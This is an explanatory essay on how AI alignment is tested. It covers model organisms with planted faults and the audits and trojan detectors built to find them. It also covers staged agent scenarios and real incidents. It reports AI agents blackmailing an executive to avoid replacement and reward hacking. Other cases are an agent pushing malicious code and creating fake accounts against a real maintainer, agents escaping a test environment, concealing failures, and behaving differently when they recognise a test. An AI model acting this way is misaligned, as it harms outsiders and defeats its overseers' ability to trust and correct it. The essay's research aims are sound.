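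3. They checked the result. A language model scored each organism's answers in 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, and 50 new prompts tested whether the organism still confessed.

All the organisms showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama and confessed far less after the second step. Those trained on documents still confessed more readily than those trained on conversations.

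If the fault should appear only under certain conditions, the makers also have to test the model without those conditions. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained medical models with biases, including one towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They measured how often the model made this diagnosis in cases about women and in the same cases without that detail. A model that diagnoses everyone with rheumatoid arthritis would do well on the first measure, but its fault would not be the one its makers intended. Hubinger and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in 2024 for their "sleeper agents", an early set of models with hidden deceptive behaviour.

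AuditBench has no *clean controls*, which are models without a planted fault, used to measure how often a method raises a false alarm. The investigator names ten possible behaviours and succeeds if any of them is right, even if the other nine are wrong. The investigator also gets no credit for finding a real flaw that Llama had before the fault was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such flaws complicate the scoring.

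### Games with human investigators

In an *auditing game*, one group makes a model organism and another group investigates it without knowing the fault. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four investigating teams found the objective. AuditBench took the ideas of training on documents and training against confessions from this organism.

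One of the techniques available to the teams was the *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates while processing text, into features that people can often interpret. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit the teams' success to inspecting these features. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which requires no access to the activations. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

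Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. All four teams also investigated the same model, so the game can't show whether the techniques would work on a different fault. People who know the answer can't play again.

*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of model organisms, ten in all, but used only one team of investigators. They say this was not enough to estimate detection rates. Some techniques, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues don't count this as strong evidence that the techniques would have helped the team to win. Entrants in the highway problem likewise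 all knew which agent was adversarial.

### How the training recipe changed the ranking of tools

To get repeatable results, AuditBench uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. The investigator can always chat with the organism, and in most tests it has one other tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each organism with each of 13 tool configurations.

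With chat alone, the investigator found the fault in 35.5% of runs. The best tool was a form of *text completion*, in which the organism continues raw text instead of conversing. An auxiliary model wrote many varied openings and the investigator received all the continuations, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, text completion was no better than chat, and in two thirds of runs it never used the tool. The test therefore measures the investigator's skill as well as the tool, as earlier shared problems did with their human entrants.

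The averages hide large differences between the training recipes. In this table, *white-box* tools are those that read or change the model's activations:

| Planted with | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone | Text completion with an auxiliary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
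| Conversations | Weaker | Within 1 point | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points above chat |

Half of the organisms were trained on documents and half on conversations, so text completion must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the conversation-trained half. The tool would have appeared to nearly solve the problem on a benchmark made entirely of document-trained organisms, and to hardly help on one made entirely of conversation-trained organisms. Text completion works unusually well on document-trained organisms because a model that has learned from raw documents is likely to reproduce parts of them when it continues raw text.

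The tools' tuning may also partly explain why they did worse on the organisms with stronger concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 of the organisms, all of which had the weaker training against confession.

Some tools lowered the investigator's success rate. One of them, which adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations, reduced it to 22.3%. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads. Clean controls would have shown how often this happens with a harmless model.

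### Traces of the training data

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a more direct reason to doubt results from model organisms. They looked at what fine-tuning does to a model's activations on text that has nothing to do with the planted fault. For each of the first five *tokens* (words or parts of words) of 10,000 random web texts, they calculated

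difference = activations after fine-tuning − activations before,

at the middle layer of the network, and averaged it over all the texts. They then translated the result into words. If the fine-tuning had nothing to do with these texts, we might expect the average difference to mean very little. But across the model organisms, between 20% and 80% of the words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they included "culinary". When Minder and colleagues added the difference to the model's activations as it answered ordinary questions, it produced text resembling its training data. A request for a joke about a barista and a physicist led one model, which had learned to love cats, to offer "a cozy cat coffee".

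They gave this information to an investigator, again a language model, and tested it on 33 organisms. The investigator could also put a limited number of questions to the models before and after fine-tuning. A grader scored its description of the training from 1 to 5:

| What the investigator had | Grade of at least 2 (broad subject) | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and 5 questions | 91% of organisms | 30% |
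| Traces and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No traces and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favouring cake-related text whatever the context. To test this, they substituted the original model's values for the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if they had overfitted. The third had changed so much during fine-tuning that almost any substitution disrupted it.

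Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. One ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced them substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2. But the added text also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in one small Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

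An interpretability method can therefore succeed on a model organism by detecting recent training on a single subject. This would be little help with a fault that came from a small part of a large and varied training set. The investigator also needed the model from before the fine-tuning for comparison. The traces remained readable when Minder and colleagues used the still earlier version from before chat training, but a model whose fault developed gradually may have no suitable earlier version.

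### One behaviour, many recipes

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the training method still matters when the behaviour is equally strong. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 model organisms with seven methods, adjusting the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried four white-box techniques, including the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

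The results differed widely between recipes, and a recipe that made one quirk easy to find could make another hard to find. Changing only the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences were probably not due to chance. All but one recipe added the quirk after the model's normal training. The other worked the quirk into the data for one of the normal training stages, which Szablewski and colleagues consider more realistic. It usually produced organisms among the hardest to interpret.

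They also made 96 organisms by *distillation*, in which a second model learns from the first one's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41% of cases for the original organisms but only 16% for the distilled ones, although the quirk was about equally strong in both. This may be because the original organisms were trained on artificial-looking texts, while the distilled ones' training data contained the quirk only among a model's normal answers.

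Unlike Minder and colleagues, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirk. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and about equally easy to find in four. The two studies used different techniques, but their controls may also explain part of the disagreement. Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant, whereas in the earlier experiments the planted belief became weaker as the share of ordinary text grew. Some of the apparent effect of mixing in those experiments may therefore have come from the weaker belief.

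Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do it. Mixing made the written reasoning of their medical organisms less natural because the models picked up the style of the added conversations. With one data set, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Mixing was also unnecessary for these organisms because their activations showed almost no traces even without it.

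Their main concern is damage to the model's other abilities. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured whether the planted behaviour was present, but none had fully reported how well the model could still hold a conversation. One public collection contains models that decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule and were trained to answer only "yes" or "no". When an investigator asked one for its reasons, it gave none. An investigator who can only talk to such a model has a disadvantage they would not have with a normal one.

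Damage can also hinder white-box tools. The *logit lens* translates a model's intermediate activations into words as if they were its final output. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, it revealed more about the quirk in those that had kept more of their general knowledge. In the medical organisms, the relationship depended on the bias. A similar tool revealed more about racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, and they don't support a simple rule that a less damaged organism is an easier or a harder test.

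Wang and colleagues propose to repair some of the damage by moving the organism's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, part of the way back to the original model's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights.

The organism is unchanged at q = 1 and loses its fault at q = 0. In one model with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved towards the original model's. At q = 0.6 the bias was too weak to use.

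### What detectors learned in TrojAI

The longest experience with planted faults comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. A *trojan* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a patch in an image or a particular phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers trained many models with and without trojans and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted detectors, and the US standards institute NIST ran them on the secret models. Unlike AuditBench, TrojAI had clean controls in every detection round.

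The teams settled mainly on *weight analysis*, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, and *trigger inversion*, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. Weight analysis suited fine-tuned models, because they all start from the same source and a detector can examine what has changed. Trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. The organisers trained from scratch whenever they could, to make the problem harder and more realistic, but they fine-tuned all the large language models because training them from scratch would have cost too much. This budget constraint favoured weight analysis, but trigger inversion was still arguably the more successful approach as the models grew.

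Several results suggest that detectors learned properties of the organisers' recipe as well as of trojans in general:

- In the image rounds, some detectors did well in the round for which their makers had built them and poorly on the models from other rounds. Others performed better on the public training models than on the secret ones. Some teams' later detectors did work on a wider range of rounds.
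- In one experiment, a simple test of a language model's activations had to recognise when a trojan was active. It scored 0.998 on average if the organisers had trained the model to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 if the response could come anywhere later. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.
- In a round with large language models, every trojan had to work more than 95% of the time. Four teams had perfect detectors. On 12 models with less reliable trojans, the results varied, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on answering questions, however, weaker trojans made little difference.

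The second result is the clearest because a detail of the training data, where the response appears, mattered more for detection than how reliably the trojan worked.

TrojAI also showed that a control model's "clean" label can be wrong. Networks sometimes learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts *natural trojans*. If a detector flags a model labeled clean that has such a shortcut, the scoring counts this as a false alarm, although the detector may have found a real weakness.

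### The objection from artificial faults

Biologists use mice and fruit flies as model organisms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes a continuing debate about how such organisms represent other systems. The essay *on model organisms 1* points out that biologists found their organisms in the wild, and that these organisms share an ancestor and an evolutionary history with the species they stand for. A language model with a planted fault is more like a mouse whose genes researchers have altered. Either can show what a particular change does, but not that the change would arise on its own or look the same if it did.

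*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, by the research group Arcadia Alignment, adds evidence that the artificial origin is sometimes obvious. The group tested smaller versions of the AuditBench organisms, based on a model called Qwen. The organisms that had been trained on documents mentioned PRISM-4 or its invented maker in 15% of 18,584 answers, although they had not been instructed to play PRISM-4. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattering organism credited PRISM-4's communication patterns. One organism also failed to use its reasoning section properly in almost half of its answers.

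An AuditBench researcher replied that the team had trained the Qwen versions without reasoning, which probably explained that failure, and that its main results came from the Llama versions. This answers the point about reasoning but not the one about leaked training data. In the same discussion, independent researchers reported a tool that looks for text to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. An investigator using this tool found the AuditBench faults 73% of the time, more often than with any tool in the original study. A model that had become deceptive in ordinary training would have no such training documents to leak.

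Another reply is that a planted fault doesn't have to be natural if it is at least as hard to find as a real one. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) distinguishes organisms that show how faults could arise in realistic training, organisms built to have a property that researchers want to study, and worst cases for testing safety methods. Ward counts AuditBench among the worst cases. Researchers hope that a method that succeeds on a worst case will also succeed on a real one, but this requires a reason to believe that the organism is harder to audit. The readable traces and leaked documents suggest that many organisms are easier. Sheshadri and colleagues say that theirs may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely.

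A better defence of training models to misbehave is that researchers who wait for natural faults may find none to test, and when one does appear, nobody has a complete account of it to check results against. The TrojAI evaluators looked for agents that learned on their own to behave well at first and turn harmful later. They found none in the environments they tried, but could easily train agents to do it.

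Planted faults are still useful for finding weaknesses in a method. If a tool can't detect a sycophantic model that leaks its own training documents, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler one. Success is harder to interpret, so Ward suggests building the same kind of model organism in several independent ways and trusting the results that agree. The average gain from white-box tools in AuditBench would not pass this test, because the gain was clear for only one of the four training recipes.

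## Staged scenarios and real incidents as tests of AI agents

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what to look for, but they don't learn whether an ordinary model would misbehave. To find out, they stage a situation in which an unmodified model could break a rule. Such a test is useful only if the agent's behaviour in it shows what the agent would do elsewhere. In 2026, agents attacked real people and companies during several tests, which gave researchers real incidents to compare with behaviour in staged situations.

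### A supervisor who is sometimes absent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents an early set of staged tests. In each test, a simple agent moves around a small grid and learns from a reward. The designers also calculate a second score that the agent never receives, called the performance measure, which reflects what they want the agent to do.

In one grid, the shortest route to the goal crosses a marked tile. A supervisor is present in about half of the runs, and only in those runs does the agent lose 30 points for crossing the tile. The hidden measure subtracts the points in every run. Agents trained with two standard learning algorithms learned to take the long route when the supervisor was present and the shortcut otherwise. Anyone who tested them only with the supervisor present would have concluded that they avoid the tile.

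A grid's designers can write the hidden measure as an exact formula. That is rarely possible for a language model's behavior, so current tests usually have another language model judge it.

### Auditors, simulated tools and judges

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, in October 2025. A test has four steps:

1. A researcher writes a *seed*, a short description of a situation in ordinary language.
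2. An *auditor*, which is a language model, develops the seed into a scene. It writes the instructions for the model under test, plays the user and invents tools, such as an email account.
3. The model under test responds. If it uses a tool, nothing happens outside the conversation, and the auditor makes up a plausible result. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try something else.
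4. A *judge*, also a language model, reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception.

The first release had 111 seeds. Version 2, from January 2026, added 70 more and a check for auditor messages that look artificial.

Because the auditor reacts to each reply, two models that start from the same seed may face quite different situations. This helps find failures but makes models harder to compare. Anthropic designed a second tool, Bloom, to measure how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Bloom generates many scenarios from a description of the behaviour and runs them. A judge scores each run from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of runs that score at least 7.

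Bloom's developers tested it on ten quirks that they had instructed models to show. It distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of them, and for the tenth, the ordinary model behaved much the same way. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour that occurs in its scenarios, but not that the scenarios resemble real use. Simulated tools can differ from real ones, just as the highway simulator differed from its specification.

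In Petri's first results, models sometimes tried to report a company for wrongdoing even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have reacted partly to the kind of story they were in. A high rate of whistleblowing in such scenarios might therefore be weak evidence of how a model would treat a real company's records.

### Blackmail at an invented company

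*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario test, gave 16 models control of an email account at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Lynch and colleagues also varied whether the model was about to be replaced and whether its goal conflicted with the company's. Either factor alone was enough to make some models blackmail the executive, and blackmail disappeared when both were absent. These comparisons are more informative than the 96% figure because they show which features of the story mattered.

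Critics objected that the story left the model few other options and put the compromising email where the model could hardly miss it. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged both points and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research on AI scheming more broadly. They compared this research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers relied on anecdotes, used too few controls and described animals in human terms.

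The study shows that a model can do something its developers trained it not to do, and one clear case is enough to establish that. The rates are harder to defend as predictions, because they describe how models respond to one carefully constructed story, and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in an office.

### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

*Reward hacking* means passing a task's check without doing the task as intended. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end of the ranking, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

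The tracker counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary as cheating. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Many people would call that careless or destructive rather than cheating. A definition limited to deceiving the scorer might have produced a different ranking.

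Even a seemingly clear case of reward hacking can depend on one phrase in the instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess against a strong program. The instructions said that the test was about "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never mentioned it in its final answer. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of 5 attempts, and lost. Even with so few attempts, such a large change is very unlikely to be chance. Hoang concludes that the original wording allowed more than one reading. But the definition also came close to forbidding the engine, so Astra may have understood the original wording and obeyed the new version because its rule was clearer. That explanation fits better with Astra's failure to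 mention the engine.

The choice of scenarios affects the scores too. Gray Swan averages the cheating rate over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. An engineer could avoid the first model's weakness much more easily. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, which could reflect either pattern. If Gray Swan added one scenario in which GPT-6.2 Astra always cheated, Astra's score would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%.

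Small differences between models are also uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so it and Gemini 4 Neon could rank in either order. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, however, is far too large to be noise.

Gray Swan writes the scenarios itself and keeps them private so they don't end up in training data. This protects against the overfitting that SV-COMP's public tasks allow, but outsiders can't check whether a scenario is ambiguous, as the chess test was. According to Faisal, the company pays for its public tests itself and also sells private ones to AI developers.

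*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable ways to cheat into ordinary computing tasks and has a program record whether the agent uses them, because human and model judges can both miss a cheat. This makes detection reliable for the built-in cheats, much as it is for a planted fault, but the program can't detect a cheat that nobody anticipated.

The tracker matters to most readers because of the assumption that such cheating suggests worse behavior "in settings where the stakes are higher", which Cawley (2026) quotes in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A real case that fits is the attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline test environment and, Faisal reports, looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages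 on an unapproved bulletin board.

That case also points to a gap in tests of single agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. The cheating rate was 94% if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So a low cheating rate for an agent tested alone does not guarantee a low rate in a team.

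### A real incident turned into a test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could hack by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

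Nobody had designed this as a test of alignment, but the conditions were unusual. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and said that this pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. AISI had also not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, software regularly replaces the earlier part of an agent's transcript with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model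 whether the maintainer was real and whether an attack was within the rules.

Their edits added that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

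Mythos 5 would have done well on a test consisting only of questions. Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

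The replay begins with an attack already under way, so it measures whether the other models will abandon Mythos 5's plan rather than whether they would have made one themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a broader test of 100 simulated hacking exercises in Petri, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise, and the model decided whether to attack.

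| Model | Delivered malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
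| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack in the replay, but they almost never carried one out here. This is probably the investigation's clearest evidence that an attack rate depends on both the model and the situation. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would have been wrong or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's reasons might not stop.

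Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of the original runs, delivered malicious code in 60% of the simulated exercises and attacked in all samples of the replay without a prohibition. These rates count different actions from different starting points, and none of them estimates how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in ordinary work. The simulations did reproduce the same kind of behaviour, including Mythos 5's claim that the victims were simulated. It sometimes argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for a coding assistant, although many human programmers have such a file.

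The two models with published figures in both tests rank the same way in each. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. In AISI's test, Opus 5 attacked in 1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 0%. These results are consistent with minor cheating predicting serious misconduct, but two models from one company are too few to establish it.

### Evaluation awareness

In all of these tests, the model may recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*), which may change how it behaves. The test then has the same effect as the supervisor in the grid, and good behaviour may disappear when the test ends.

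By 2025, models could often tell when they were being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, and a human baseline scored 0.92. Both humans and models did better on agent transcripts than on chat transcripts.

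Recognising a test matters only if it affects behaviour. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence from experiments that changed how much a model's reasoning referred to evaluation. Covert rule-breaking became less common when these references increased and more common when they decreased.

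Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated from its belief that someone is testing its alignment. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it expects no real victim, so the test may overstate the danger. The test may understate the danger if the model thinks its alignment is being tested and behaves especially well as a result.

Both beliefs were common in some of the newer models. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others, so Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their conclusions about the replay. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The first figure excludes any suspicion the model did not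 write down, and the second may include guesses prompted by the question. Newer Anthropic models mentioned the possibility much more often than Mythos 5 and attacked much less.

Better training or better recognition of tests could explain that combination. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. The reasons in the table don't show which explanation is right, because a model that has recognised an alignment test could also write that an attack is out of scope.

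Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says that its surroundings are simulated, because models also say this when it is false. Mythos 5, for example, called real people "personas". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. An agent that behaves well only when it believes its surroundings are real is dangerous if it can mistake real surroundings for simulated ones.

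This reply does not cover good behaviour. More realistic scenarios may help, and Petri tries to make its scenarios more realistic by checking for artificial messages. But GPT-6 Astra's 89% figure came from tests in AISI's own version of Petri.

Researchers can also study unstaged agent behavior. After the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases of similar severity. This is reassuring about those transcripts, although an earlier search of 141,000 had missed the fourth case because it left out a set of transcripts with internet access. The larger search also doesn't give a useful incident rate, since many of the agents in those transcripts could not have reached a real system.

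*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into categories. Of these reports, 43.4% involve "overeagerness", 17.2% involve destructive actions, and 6.0% involve reward hacking. Severe harm is described in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many sessions went without incident for each one reported. They can still help designers of staged tests decide which situations to include, since a benchmark limited to reward hacking would leave out most of what these users complained about.

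## Whether the lessons of formal methods carry over to alignment

The case for applying the formal-methods record to alignment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The design of shared problems affected which formal methods looked successful.
2. It did so by identifiable routes. Entrants chose which part of a problem to solve, they judged their own solutions, a few groups supplied most of the entries, and the simulator did not match the text.
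3. The same routes operate in alignment testbeds.
4. The designers of alignment testbeds should therefore close these routes.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) carries ideas about *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, from older engineering fields into AI safety. People who recommend safety cases for AI often point to their record in safety-critical industries, but the paper argues that this record is relevant only if the techniques behind it carry over too. The same condition applies to shared problems. Even if an alignment testbed resembles the steam boiler problem, the lessons carry over only if the routes in premise 2 work in both.

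### How good is the evidence from formal methods?

The evidence from formal methods has no controls. Nobody gave the steam boiler problem to the same teams with and without a compulsory failure protocol, and there is no similar field without shared problems to compare with. The steam boiler, landing gear and dialysis machine problems therefore show only that the design of the problems probably mattered.

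A few cases are closer to an experiment because the design changed while the entrants stayed the same, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the results. At SV-COMP 2026, the way the organisers combined the categories decided which tool won. In the highway problem, one neural network never crashed in ordinary simulated traffic but crashed almost every time with the worst brakes and traffic that the problem's text allowed. But these cases concern scoring and how well the simulator matched the problem's text. There is weaker evidence that the free choice of subproblem and the selection of entrants changed how methods appeared to rank.

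FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, is a counterexample from AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. A serious design fault can therefore leave the ranking almost unchanged, probably because a faulty problem lowers every model's score by about the same amount. Premise 1 is safest for design choices that affect entrants unequally.

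### The same routes in alignment

*Free choice* is less of a problem within an alignment test than it was with the steam boiler. AuditBench, for example, gives every auditing tool the same models to investigate. But developers still choose which test results to publish. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that, as always, the charts in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 are "somewhat selected".

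AI developers often judge their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the company based on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The order was reversed in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, where Astra delivered malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs and Sol in 7%.

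Both results may be accurate. The two tests count different actions, and Astra often stated that AISI's simulated results were fabricated, so it may have expected no real victim. But a reader would conclude that Astra was much safer than its predecessor from OpenAI's figures alone, and much less safe from AISI's alone. Developers do publish some bad news. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failures when programming twice as often in the company's internal tests, although the headline omits the baseline for that comparison.

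*Selection of entrants* is less of a concern when the entrants are models, because a tester can include any public model whether or not its developer wants to take part. It remains a concern when the entrants are methods. The AuditBench team, for example, built both the models and the tools it compared. A challenge can still attract many entrants. The planetary rover problem of 2026 drew two solutions, but the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, drew 8,466 teams in the same year, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The contest paid out nearly a million dollars.

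The mismatch between text and simulator is probably worse in alignment. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that applies formal methods to AI, warns that guarantees are "only as good as the model". In the highway problem, researchers could list the differences because they had a written specification to compare with the simulator. A staged scenario about an office email account has no specification of the office, so nobody can list the differences.

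### The same model with different software around it

A language model's results on an alignment testbed can also depend on its *harness*, the software that determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. Harness effects hardly appear in the formal-methods record. ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, shows how much the harness can matter.

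ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. The standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table adds Faisal's figures for newer models. The second figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the setup. It was presumably obtained with an adapter, because it is far above the standard score.

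| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
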